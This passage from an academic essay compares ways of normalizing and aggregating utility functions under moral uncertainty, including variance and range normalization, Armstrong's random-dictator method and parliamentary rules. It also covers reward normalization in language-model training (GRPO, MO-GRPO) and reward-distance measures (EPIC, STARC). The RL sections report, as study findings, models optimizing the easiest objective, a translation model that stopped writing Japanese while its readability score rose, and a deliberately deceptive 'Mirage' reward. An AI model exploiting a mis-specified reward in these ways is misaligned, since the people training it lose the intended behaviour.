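The article's theorem about voting power shows the role of the prior. It assumes that there are countably many options and that each decision offers finitely many of them. One probability distribution, P, gives the chance of facing each decision, and another, Q, represents ignorance about how the rest of the person's credence is spread over normalized theories.

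In each decision, let S be the expected value of the options under Q. Adding a small credence p in a theory T changes S to pT + (1 − p)S. If T favours A over B, the chance that this reverses their order is close to

p × f × (T(A) − T(B)),

where f is the probability density of an exact tie between A and B under S. Multiplying this by the gap once more gives the expected gain, as in the informal version of the argument.

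To get from one pair of options to all of them, the theorem needs several assumptions:

- Q has a smooth distribution and gives almost every combination of values a positive density.
- Swapping the labels of options makes no difference to the distribution of S, so f is the same for every pair in a decision.
- Under P, whether one option appears in a decision is independent of which others do.
- A technical bound keeps the expected effects finite.

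Write P(A) for the chance that A appears in a decision. Under these assumptions, a normalization gives every theory the same expected gain if and only if the sum over all pairs of

P(A) × P(B) × (T(A) − T(B))²

is the same for every theory.

If each option has the same value in every decision, this amounts to variance normalization with the reference measure P(A)/s, where s is the sum of P(A) over all options. This sum is the average number of options in a decision. The weights P(A)/s add up to 1, and the theorem's sum is 2s² times the variance of T under them. The factor 2s² is the same for every theory, so it cancels.

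The assumptions also rule out equal weights on an infinite set. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if infinitely many independent events have probabilities with an infinite sum, then infinitely many of them happen with probability 1. Decisions with finitely many options therefore require the sum s to be finite, and infinitely many equal positive numbers can't have a finite sum.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues only suspect that the theorem extends to uncountable sets. In a continuous range of cubes, for example, each exact size normally has probability zero, so an integral has to replace the sum. The assumption about labels may be a bigger obstacle, because most people care less about the difference between cubes with sides of 0.50 and 0.51 centimetres than about the difference between cubes with sides of 0.1 and 0.9. Near-ties are therefore more common between similar cubes.

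Suppose the typical difference in value between two cubes is proportional to the difference in their sides. The density f is then inversely proportional to the difference in sides, so we divide each squared utility gap by that difference. For decisions between two cubes whose sides are uniform and independent, this lowers the exchange rate between the person who wants a wide cube and the person who wants to save material from 1.018 to 0.979. The best side rises only from 0.572 to 0.583 centimetres, but the largest cube is now better than none. Measuring similarity by volume would give a different correction, so parameterization would affect both the weights and the similarities.

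### A psychological fact as the basis for comparison

Any measure that gives positive weight to every region could be some subjective Bayesian's prior, so the proposal doesn't narrow the range of exchange rates derived earlier. Two people could agree about the consequences of every option and have the same credence in every moral theory, yet the proposal could require them to act differently because they started life with different expectations about which choices they would face.

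One reply is that a person's credences in moral theories are psychological facts too, and everyone in this debate lets those credences affect what the person should do. But arguments and evidence can change a person's credence in a theory, whereas the fundamental prior is useful here because nothing the person learns can change it.

That stability also weakens the link with equal say. The researcher who experiments on animals would keep using the student's figure of 7.1 units, or one based on some still earlier expectation, in half of all decisions. The theorem gives theories equal influence on average over the decisions that the prior expects, but the person may actually face a very different mix. With current credences, the average would match the person's best estimate of that mix, but the scales would keep shifting.

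Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise a related objection to their own view, which is that if the exchange rate may vary from person to person, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't also vary over time. They acknowledge that this could be a reason to use current credences, and that their other arguments would still work. They resist this because of the problem with planning ahead, which arises only within one life. That seems right if normalization is just a way for one person to make decisions. But if it is supposed to reveal how two theories really compare, variation between people is just as troubling as variation over time.

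It is also doubtful that everyone has a fundamental prior, though the article assumes that the decision-maker does. A person's bets can at best reveal their current credences. When people update on evidence, they set the probability of everything it excludes to zero, so their current credences don't show how likely those possibilities once seemed. Many different priors could have led to the same credences, and these priors can give different exchange rates.

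### What objective Bayesians would need

An objective Bayesian who thinks that rationality fixes the prior avoids these worries, but has to say what the prior is. The candidates are again symmetry, maximum entropy and simplicity, as in the previous section, so a parameter still has to be chosen. If the right prior favours outcomes with short descriptions, total utilitarianism has no finite variance and so cannot be normalized by it.

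The best reply is that objective Bayesians need an answer anyway, because their account of scientific reasoning depends on one, and variance normalization can use whatever answer they find. But a rough answer can be good enough for science without being good enough for normalization because, as with simplicity measures, observations can correct a prediction but not a reference measure. Suppose one statistician at the cube factory starts by treating side length as uniform and another starts by treating volume as uniform. If both are prepared to learn from a sample, they will make nearly the same predictions after measuring a few thousand cubes, but their exchange rates will still be 1.018 and 0.671.

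### Whose prior counts for a group?

Normalizing each person's utilities by that person's own prior can give different weights to people who want the same thing. Suppose two people's utilities both equal the width of a cube, which is between 0 and 1. One expects the width to be uniformly distributed, and the other expects the volume to be. The standard deviations of their utilities are 0.289 and 0.194, so after normalization the second person's wishes count 1.49 times as much.

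So the group needs a common prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that it needs common probabilities anyway. They cite the philosopher John Broome's result that if people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't always be both coherent and in line with what all its members prefer.

For example, Ann is sure that it will rain and Ben is sure that it won't, so they bet $10 on it, each paying a bookmaker a $1 fee. Both prefer the bet to no bet, but together they end up $2 poorer whether or not it rains. A group that adds up its members' gains would therefore reject the bet, whatever single probability it assigned to rain.

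This shows that a group already needs shared probabilities for the weather. Those are easier to agree on than a shared prior over options, because forecasts and past records bring people's current credences closer together, and nothing comparable does this for their priors. The common prior also determines how much each member counts, as well as what the group expects to happen. Averaging the members' priors would give an answer. In the dispute between the person who wants a wide cube and the person who wants to save material, an even mixture of uniform side and uniform volume gives an exchange rate of 0.883 and a best side of 0.614 centimetres. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each prior gets in the mixture.

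### Weighting the policies of an artificial agent

With an artificial agent, one can define the measure over what the agent could do instead of what it believes. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* normalizes over policies because they are what the agent really controls. Equal weights are the default for a finite set of deterministic policies, but the paper also allows other weights, perhaps based on each policy's complexity.

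Equal weights on policies favour goals that are hard to achieve. Suppose an agent makes 30 yes-or-no choices. One utility function is 1 if the first ten are all correct, another is 1 if the remaining twenty are all correct, and both are otherwise 0. About one policy in a thousand achieves the easier goal, and about one in a million achieves the harder one. Their normalized stakes are about 32 and 1,024, so the harder goal counts 32 times as much just because a random policy is less likely to achieve it.

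This may be defensible as another case of a theory putting all its influence into a small region, but it makes the scale hard to estimate. One commenter on the post notes that listing every policy is usually impractical, and suggests variance because one can estimate it by sampling. But a sample of a thousand random policies has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including one that achieves the harder goal. The estimated standard deviation is then almost certainly zero, and a program that skips zero-variance functions would ignore the goal that should have had the most influence. Another commenter would use the policy that a randomly chosen theory prefers, rather than a random policy.

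### Scales from a model's own responses

Developers of language models use a form of variance normalization that weights outcomes by the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a prompt, one or more reward functions score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers often add them before this step, so the reward with the largest spread dominates.

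*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group and then adds the results. This is narrow variance normalization with equal credences, where the reference measure is the model's current behaviour on one prompt. The paper proves that if K rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the total approaches 1/√K as the group grows.

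They tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model had stopped writing Japanese. Normalizing the rewards separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. In 69 percent of cases, a language model judge preferred these translations to the untrained model's, compared with 36 percent for ordinary GRPO.

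Like other narrow accounts, the method hides how much is at stake. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The quality gap is ten times as large in the first group, but both groups' rewards become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after normalization. In a diagnostic run, leaving out the division by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and a higher peak.

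That run doesn't settle whether to divide when there are several rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. When they summed the rewards without dividing, the model learned to make correct calls but not to follow the format. Normalizing each reward separately improved both. They also found that models often optimize the easiest objective, even when another has a larger weight, so putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee that they influence learning equally.

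Scales based on current behaviour shift as the model learns, much as scales based on current credences shift with new evidence. *K-Score* (2026) notes that running estimates of the mean and standard deviation become a problem when the distribution of rewards changes during training. It therefore treats each observed reward as a noisy measurement and keeps adjusting the estimates. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer medical questions and instead compute each reward's mean and standard deviation from the starting model, then freeze them.

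Freezing the scale at the starting model is the closest practical counterpart to using a fundamental prior, and it has the same weakness. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the starting model passes on one response in 10,000, a pass is worth about 100 standard deviations, and it stays worth that much after training has made passes routine.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers also need a common scale when they compare reward functions without adding them, for instance to check how close a learned reward is to the intended one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. EPIC compares functions that assign a reward to each transition from a state s, through an action a, to the next state s′.

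EPIC first removes differences that don't affect which policies are best. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards, changes individual rewards but not the optimal policies. To cancel such additions, EPIC replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average requires a distribution over states, from which S and S′ are drawn independently, and a distribution over actions, from which A is drawn. The additions cancel for any choice of these distributions.

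EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a third distribution, the coverage distribution, which weights the transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. It equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two adjusted rewards after each is normalized to mean 0 and variance 1. EPIC is therefore variance normalization with the coverage distribution as the reference measure.

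In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested how much this distribution matters in a simulated maze, where a small object must get around a wall to reach a goal. They took transitions from a policy that moved at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. For each of four learned rewards, the EPIC distance from the true reward varied by less than a factor of two across these three sources, and the rewards' ranking stayed the same.

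The two alternative methods were much less stable. One searches for the closest match among equivalent rewards, and the other correlates total rewards over episodes. For each method, the table shows the ratio between two learned rewards' distances from the true reward.

| Method | Random policy | Expert policy |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Closest equivalent reward | 96 | 2 |
| Correlation of episode totals | 22 | 1.5 |

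They also designed a reward to defeat all three methods. "Mirage" is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward, in thousandths, was 17 under the random policy and 0.05 under the expert, the same as the estimated distance from the true reward to itself. The distance was large (397) only under the mixture, which went far enough to reach the spot. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 on the true reward, compared with about −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

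Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. But broad coverage has a drawback, because learned rewards are unreliable on transitions unlike those in their training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step already evaluates rewards on such transitions, since it draws the two states of each transition independently.

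*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances. These also start by removing irrelevant differences, but do so using how the environment responds to actions. They then divide each reward by a norm, a measure of its overall size, and compare the results. One possible norm is the square root of the sum of squared rewards over all transitions, which counts every transition equally. Another is the difference in expected total reward between the best and worst policies, which needs no weights on transitions.

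Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments, every distance in this family limits how much an agent can lose by following one reward instead of the other, as a fraction of the most it could lose. EPIC gives no such guarantee. The family's guarantee holds for any norm, because any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor. But that factor can be large, and the choice of norm matters in practice. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Keeping EPIC's first step but switching to norms based on the largest value lowered the correlation to 0.052.

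The proof doesn't cover continuous environments, where two norms can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. For those, Skalse and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with an integral or an average over sampled transitions. An integral over coordinates depends on whether we describe a robot arm by its joint angles or its hand position, so the problem of parameterization reappears.

Recent work suggests that sampling from good behaviour isn't a safe substitute for a uniform measure. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that cover few of the possible transitions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) computes EPIC on 1,024 transitions from competent policies. Over repeated attempts to improve a reward, its distance from the reference reward did not predict how well the resulting agents did. The rank correlation with benchmark score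 was −0.08 on robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on simulated movement tasks. The use of competent policies may partly explain this, as with Mirage, but the experiment didn't test any other kind of coverage. Rewards can also differ a great deal and still train equally good agents.

### Typical behaviour and extreme outcomes

Gleave and colleagues' guarantee depends heavily on coverage. The loss from optimizing the wrong reward is at most the EPIC distance multiplied by several factors, including one they call K. K must be large enough that K times the coverage weight of any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If an optimal policy is certain to make a transition with a weight of one in a million, K is at least a million, and the guarantee is practically worthless. If the weight of that transition is zero, no finite K exists.

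The same thing limits variance normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the typical spread of a utility function but hardly constrains its rare values. Suppose a function has standard deviation 1 over the outcomes that an agent typically produces. If its values are spread evenly over an interval, an outcome better than all but one in a million is 1.7 units above the mean. If they follow a bell curve, it is 4.8 units above. If one outcome in a million is better than the rest, and the rest are all equally good, that outcome is 1,000 units above.

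An agent that can choose only among ordinary outcomes would rarely notice these differences, and a sample of a thousand outcomes would probably not reveal the 1,000-unit one. For an agent that can find the best outcome in a million, that outcome matters nearly 600 times as much on one of these functions as on another, even though normalization gives them all the same variance. If the agent can reach outcomes that never occur in typical behaviour, as in Mirage, the gap has no upper limit.

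We could include the outcomes of strong optimization in the reference measure, as the mixed policy did for the maze. But an agent's behaviour when it optimizes the normalized sum depends on the scales, which depend on the measure. Even if we could predict the result, we would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

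## Setting scales without a measure over outcomes

Priors, parameters and samples of behaviour all set scales by determining how much each outcome counts. Other methods use only a few outcomes, such as the best and worst for each theory, or compare theories through something they have in common. Describing the outcomes differently can't change the results of these methods, but each method needs some other input.

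### Best and worst outcomes

Range normalization gives each utility function's worst outcome the value 0 and its best outcome the value 1. Economists call the rule that adds the normalized functions relative utilitarianism. For the two people choosing a cube with a side of up to 1 centimetre, u = L and v = −L³ both have a range of 1, so the exchange rate is 1 and the best side is 1/√3, or about 0.577 centimetres. The same cube is best whether we describe the cubes by side, volume or any other parameter.

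*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two.

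*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example of why Arrow's condition is too strong. One person assigns three options the utilities 1, 0 and α, and another assigns them 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, although the third option is a good compromise when α is 0.95 and a bad one when α is 0.05. Relative utilitarianism gives the options totals of 1, 1 and 2α, so the third is best if α is above one half and worst if α is below one half.

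Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's condition. Their axiom requires only that people's preferences about redundant options not affect how society ranks the rest. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and another available option or lottery. An exact copy of an option is therefore redundant, so copying options can't change the result.

Variance normalization violates this axiom under almost any measure, so anyone who accepts the axiom has to reject it. If two people change their minds about some outcomes in the middle of the range, those outcomes may be redundant both before and after, but the standard deviations change, which usually changes the exchange rate. However, the axiom also forbids distinguishing Bipolar theories from Outlier theories, and the main complaint against range normalization was that it fails to distinguish them. So the argument from the axiom is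 only as strong as the view that how common each utility level is should not matter.

Karni and Weymark list six axiomatizations of relative utilitarianism and add their own. Brandl's version also covers people who disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 90 percent likely and Ben thinks it is 10 percent likely. A gamble gives Ann's favourite outcome if it rains and Ben's favourite if it doesn't, and each values the other's favourite at 0. Both expect a utility of 0.9 from the gamble. A safe alternative is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben, so neither objects to the gamble, but only because each expects to win. Brandl's axioms require society to average the two beliefs and add the normalized utilities. With the chance of rain averaged to 50 percent, the gamble is worth 0.5 to each person, for a total of 1, while the safe alternative has a total of 1.7.

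### Which outcomes to include

Range normalization requires a list of the outcomes that count, and its results are very sensitive to the most extreme outcomes on that list. If cubes can have sides of up to M centimetres, the range of u is M and the range of v is M³. The best compromise is then a side of M/√3, so doubling M doubles it. When the method is applied to total and average utilitarianism, an extra unit of wellbeing for everyone counts equally under both theories at the largest population on the list. A measure at least lets us include enormous populations while giving them little weight.

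If there is no largest population, total utilitarianism has no finite range. Brandl assumes bounded utilities, but *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* notes that philosophers generally take choice-worthiness to have no upper or lower limit. Range normalization doesn't apply to such theories unless someone caps their utilities.

Under the zero-one rule, even an option that nobody would choose can change the scales. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. They propose measuring each person's utility range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries from which we can't make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

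This solves Tarsney's earlier problem with the abominable option. The two theories in that example differ only over which of two good options is worth 100 and which 95, and over the abominable option, which one theory values at −10,000. Ordinary range normalization gives the other theory's preference between the good options 101 times as much weight. The Pareto frontier contains only the two good options and lotteries between them, so both theories have a range of 5 there and their preferences get equal weight.

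However, the frontier depends on which theories the person considers. If the person has even a tiny credence in a third theory that ranks the abomination first, the abomination joins the frontier and the factor of 101 returns. Restricting attention to the frontier doesn't help with the cubes either. The two people disagree about every pair of sizes, so every cube is on the frontier.

### Letting a random theory decide

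Stuart Armstrong's random-dictator method replaces the worst outcome with a less arbitrary point of comparison. Suppose we pick one of the utility functions at random, with probabilities equal to our credences, and follow whichever policy is best according to it. Call this procedure r. Let πᵢ be the best policy according to Uᵢ, and let E(Uᵢ, π) be the expected value of Uᵢ under policy π. The normalized function is

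Uᵢ / (E(Uᵢ, πᵢ) − E(Uᵢ, r)).

We divide each Uᵢ by how much we lose, as measured by Uᵢ, when we maximize a randomly chosen function instead of Uᵢ. We then maximize the credence-weighted sum as usual.

Take two functions with equal credence and four options:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 10 | 0 | 7 | −1,000 |
| U₂ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Normalized total | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | −200 |

A is best according to U₁ and B is best according to U₂, so r is a coin toss between A and B. Its expected value is 5 according to U₁ and 2 according to U₂. The divisors are therefore 10 − 5 = 5 and 4 − 2 = 2, and C is chosen. Range normalization would choose B, because the terrible option D widens the range of U₁ to 1,010 and leaves U₁ with almost no influence.

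The divisors depend only on the values of the policies that r selects, so relabeling or duplicating policies has no effect. Listing D a thousand times wouldn't change the divisors, because r never selects it. Listing A twice wouldn't either, because the two copies have equal values under each function and it doesn't matter which one r selects.

With two functions and equal credence, this is the same as taking ranges over the Pareto frontier, provided that ties go to the policy the other function ranks higher, because the worst frontier option according to U₁ is then the best one according to U₂. The method can therefore handle some unbounded functions. If one person's utility is −x² and another's is −(x − 5)², each has a best outcome but no worst one, and both divisors are 12.5. The method fails if a function has no best policy, as when total utilitarianism ranks every population below some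 larger one.

A more serious objection is that the method counts credence twice. If U₁ has credence p and U₂ has credence 1 − p, r follows U₁'s best policy with probability p. A higher p therefore means a smaller loss for U₁ under r, and so a smaller divisor. The weighted sum then multiplies by p again, so the credence ratio p/(1 − p) enters squared. With credences of 90 and 10 percent, U₁ gets 81 times the weight of U₂, relative to their frontier ranges, instead of 9 times. In the cube example, with 40 percent credence in the person who wants width, the double counting lowers the best side length from 0.471 to 0.385 centimetres.

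Armstrong suggests replacing each credence with its square root, which cancels the squaring when there are two functions. But if we split a theory into two identical versions with half the credence each, their square roots add up to √2 times the original square root, so the theory would gain influence from the split alone.

When several policies tie for best, the winner can also depend on which one r selects. If we add an option A′ to the example, with value 10 under U₁ and 2 under U₂, then A and A′ are equally good under U₁, and r could select either. If r selects A, the divisor for U₂ stays at 2, and A′ wins with 3 against 2.9 for C. If r selects A′, the divisor falls to 1, and C wins with 4.4 against 4 for A′.

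We could have r choose at random between the tied options. With A and A′ equally likely, C wins by 3.4 to 3.33. If we list A three times and give each of the four tied entries the same chance, A′ wins by 3.14 to 3.11. The winner again depends on how many times we list each option, and on a continuum we would need a measure over the tied policies. Such ties are common when theories concern different things. A flatmate who cares only about temperature is indifferent among all levels of brightness, so if r follows that flatmate's best policy, nothing determines how bright the room will be.

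One could instead break the tie by choosing the tied policy that the other function ranks highest, here A′. That works for two functions, but with three or more, the others may rank the tied policies differently.

If every policy that r might select is best according to Uᵢ, the divisor is zero. Armstrong replies that we should then keep to the policies that are best according to Uᵢ and use the other functions to choose among them. A divisor close to zero is harder to defend. It gives Uᵢ enormous weight against any compromise just because the policies that are best according to the other functions happen to be nearly best according to Uᵢ.

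### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from a case where comparison seems easy. If an extra dollar raises everyone's utility by the same amount, however much they already have, we can measure everyone's gains in dollars. They generalize the dollar to a family of transformations φₜ, where φₜ changes an outcome by adding t units of something, and adding s units and then t units is the same as adding s + t at once. The family is a unit for a utility function u if

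u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every feasible t. Utility functions are comparable if they share a unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on these comparisons, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions, has to maximize the sum of the utilities.

Suppose one flatmate wants the room as warm as possible and the other wants it as bright as possible. If φₜ raises the temperature by t degrees and the brightness by 100t lux, each extra degree is worth as much to the first flatmate as each extra 100 lux is to the second. But we could instead let φₜ raise the temperature by t degrees and multiply the brightness by 2ᵗ. With the original φₜ, going from 800 to 1,000 lux is worth as much to the second flatmate as two extra degrees are to the first. With the new one, it is worth as much as about a third of a degree.

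Relabelling brightness changes neither of these transformations, so the method is invariant to relabelling. But choosing between them requires deciding which steps in brightness are equal, as choosing a parameter did. The flatmates' preferences don't determine which steps are equal, because Caradonna and Raines start from rankings of outcomes without lotteries.

Some of the best-known ways of adding utilities differ only in the unit they use. Suppose people rank lotteries over several money prizes, and everyone prefers more money to less.

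One simple unit is a shift of probability between prizes in fixed proportions, which raises each person's expected utility at a constant rate. Dividing each person's utility by that rate and adding the results gives a weighted sum of expected utilities, the form economist John Harsanyi defended. If the unit shifts probability from the worst prize to the best, each person's rate is the full range of their utility, so the sum is the one used in relative utilitarianism.

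Another way to define a common unit is to multiply the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor and assign the remaining probability to the worst prize. This multiplies each person's utility, measured from the worst prize, by that factor, so its logarithm rises by the same amount for everyone. Adding the logarithms ranks lotteries by the product of the utilities, which is the Nash rule. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't affect this ranking, but moving their zero point does, so the Nash rule needs an agreed worst outcome instead of a scale.

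Caradonna and Raines show that, for sufficiently varied groups, every possible common unit gives one of these rules or a mixture of them. This explains how the rules are related, but if several units are available, they write, "additional economic or normative considerations are required" to select one.

In the cube example, much depends on that choice. No transformation of the cubes benefits both people, because one wants a larger cube and the other a smaller one. Lotteries over cubes make a common unit possible. Suppose the unit moves probability from an even gamble between no cube and the largest cube to a guaranteed cube with side s. The person who wants width gains s − 0.5 per unit of probability, and the person who wants to save material gains 0.5 − s³. Both gain if s is between 0.5 and about 0.794.

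If s is 0.6, the exchange rate is 0.1/0.284, or 0.35, and the best side is 0.973 centimetres. If s is 0.7, the rate is 1.27 and the best side is 0.512 centimetres. As s varies between 0.5 and 0.794, the exchange rate takes every positive value, whereas choosing a measure could only give rates above 1/3. For two people, the common unit therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of a measure with an arbitrary choice of s, which allows a slightly wider range of rates. In a larger group, the common unit has the same advantage as a single measure, because one choice fixes everyone's scale.

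### Shared content

Theories sometimes agree about the value of something, which gives them a common scale without anyone having to choose one. In an example from Tarsney's dissertation, Alice is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. Pleasure has the same value under both theories she considers. Under the second, beauty is also valuable, and the theory specifies how much of it is worth a unit of pleasure. She can therefore count pleasure in full and multiply the value of beauty by her credence in the second theory.

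Suppose Alice can fund a festival that produces 10 units of pleasure, or a garden that produces 4 units of pleasure and beauty worth 9. She should choose the garden if her credence that beauty matters is above two thirds. Variance normalization raises this threshold to 74 percent if pleasure and beauty vary independently and equally widely under the reference measure. The theory that values both then has a standard deviation √2 times that of the theory that values only pleasure, and dividing by it makes pleasure count for only 71 percent as much on that theory. Since Alice has no doubt about the value of pleasure, it is hard to see why she should accept this adjustment.

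Agreement can also connect theories that have no values in common. A theory that values both pleasure and knowledge can link one that values only pleasure to one that values only knowledge, as long as all the theories that value both, and in which the person has credence, agree on the rate at which pleasure trades off against knowledge.

The method fails when the theories agree only verbally. Tarsney's Alex also divides his credence between a pleasure-only theory and one with several values, but he believes the first only if moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, and the second only if morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. Pleasure is good on both theories, but there is no obvious reason to think it is equally good on both. In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, Tarsney (2018) therefore claims only that comparisons are often possible within classes of theories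 that share strong enough principles.

Content-based comparison doesn't need a largest outcome or a finite variance, but it doesn't stop theories with enormous stakes from dominating. For example, if we set the scale so that total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person, the total view again dominates. Gustafsson considers this scaling implausible and every other one arbitrary.

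*The Hard Problem* says that all the main proposals for comparing theories face objections, some significant, but expresses optimism that one will succeed. It tentatively favors a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Carr to do without theories. On this view, a person assigns probabilities directly to claims about how valuable each option really is, and maximizes the expected value. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that such comparisons still need justifying. Someone who thinks that one option may be 7 units better than another, or 1 unit worse, has already put the two possibilities on the same scale. Those numbers are hardly easier to defend than an exchange rate between two theories.

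*The Hard Problem* is mainly about theories that only rank options, like those in the trolley case. Such theories provide no utilities to normalize, even if everyone agrees on a measure.

### Rules with no common scale

Some decision rules need only rankings. Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of pigs also matters but not that of clams, 10 percent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent that eating pork is forbidden.

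According to My Favourite Theory, people should follow the theory in which they have the most credence, so Kira should order the pie. The rule requires a way of counting theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 percent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10 percent in egoism. If each version counts as a separate theory, egoism is the favourite, although the person is 90 percent sure that it is false. This resembles the problem of listing options.

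Tarsney has suggested replacing the Borda rule with the uncovered set, which uses majority comparisons. Option A beats option B if the theories that rank A higher have more credence than those that rank B higher. A covers B if A beats B, A also beats everything B beats, and every option that beats A also beats B. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) describes this as the McKelvey version and compares it with several variants. The rule permits any option that no other option covers.

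Suppose every theory that objects to pork ranks the pie last. The linguine then beats the pie by 60 percent to 40 and the curry by 70 to 10, so it is the only uncovered option. In the earlier trolley case, doing nothing beats both flicking the switch and pushing the man by 60 to 40, so it wins no matter how many ways there are to flick the switch, and the options don't need weights.

But the rule ignores how much is at stake, and it often fails to decide. If two theories have equal credence and disagree about every pair of cubes, no cube beats any other, so every size is permissible. If three options form a cycle, all three are uncovered. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) applies the rule to assigning objects to people and finds that only two assignments are uncovered in many simulated cases, though the number can be exponentially large. On an unbounded space, the uncovered set can be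 empty. For example, if the majority view is that more people are always better, every population is covered by a larger one.

Newberry and Ord favour an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even small groups have some leverage when they bargain. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Kira's parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, which no delegate strongly opposes, so the three rules recommend three different dinners.

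If the delegates reach no deal, they face the same lottery that Armstrong's method uses. For two equal groups choosing a cube, this is a coin toss between no cube and the largest one. Both groups prefer any certain cube with a side between 0.5 and 0.794 centimetres to the coin toss, but choosing one within that range requires a theory of bargaining. The Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the two groups' gains over the coin toss, would select a side of 0.661 centimetres. The parliament's choice also depends on which motions are allowed, because permitting larger cubes changes the lottery that delegates face if bargaining fails.

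Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that no weighted sum would select. Suppose option A is worth 10 to one theory and 0 to the other, B is the reverse, and C is worth 4 to each. At every exchange rate between the theories, A or B has a higher weighted sum than C. But under the voting rule Newberry and Ord prefer, equal groups of delegates who maximize expected value would also reject C, because a coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each. The rule therefore has this advantage only if the delegates dislike risk.

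Their more basic worry is that separate votes can produce cycles and, over a series of decisions, an outcome that is worse by every theory's standards. A single vote on all of life's choices would avoid this, but nobody could carry it out. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about the facts is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, excessively timid, or intransitive. They think avoiding fanaticism about morality has nearly the same drawbacks.

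| Method | What it needs | Unchanged by relabelling outcomes? | On unbounded spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | A list of admissible outcomes | Yes | Fails without a finite best and worst value |
| Range on the Pareto frontier | A list of outcomes and of theories | Yes | Works if each range on the frontier is finite |
| Random dictator | A best policy for each theory and a rule for ties | Yes, unless a random draw settles ties | Fails if a theory has no best policy |
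| Common unit | A family of transformations | Yes, once someone has chosen the family | Can work, but not with a unit that needs a best or worst outcome |
| Shared content | A value on which the theories agree | Yes | Works, but theories with huge stakes can dominate |
| My Favourite Theory | A way of counting theories | Yes | Works if the favourite theory has a best option |
| Uncovered set | Rankings and credences | Yes | The set can be empty |
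| Parliament | Bargaining rules and a list of motions | Yes | Unclear if a theory has no best option to vote for |

### The cost of having no fixed rate

Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory also counts against some forms of normalization. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and will soon read an argument that raises their credence in one of them to 60 percent. They don't yet know which one. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory that the argument supports and 1 on the other.

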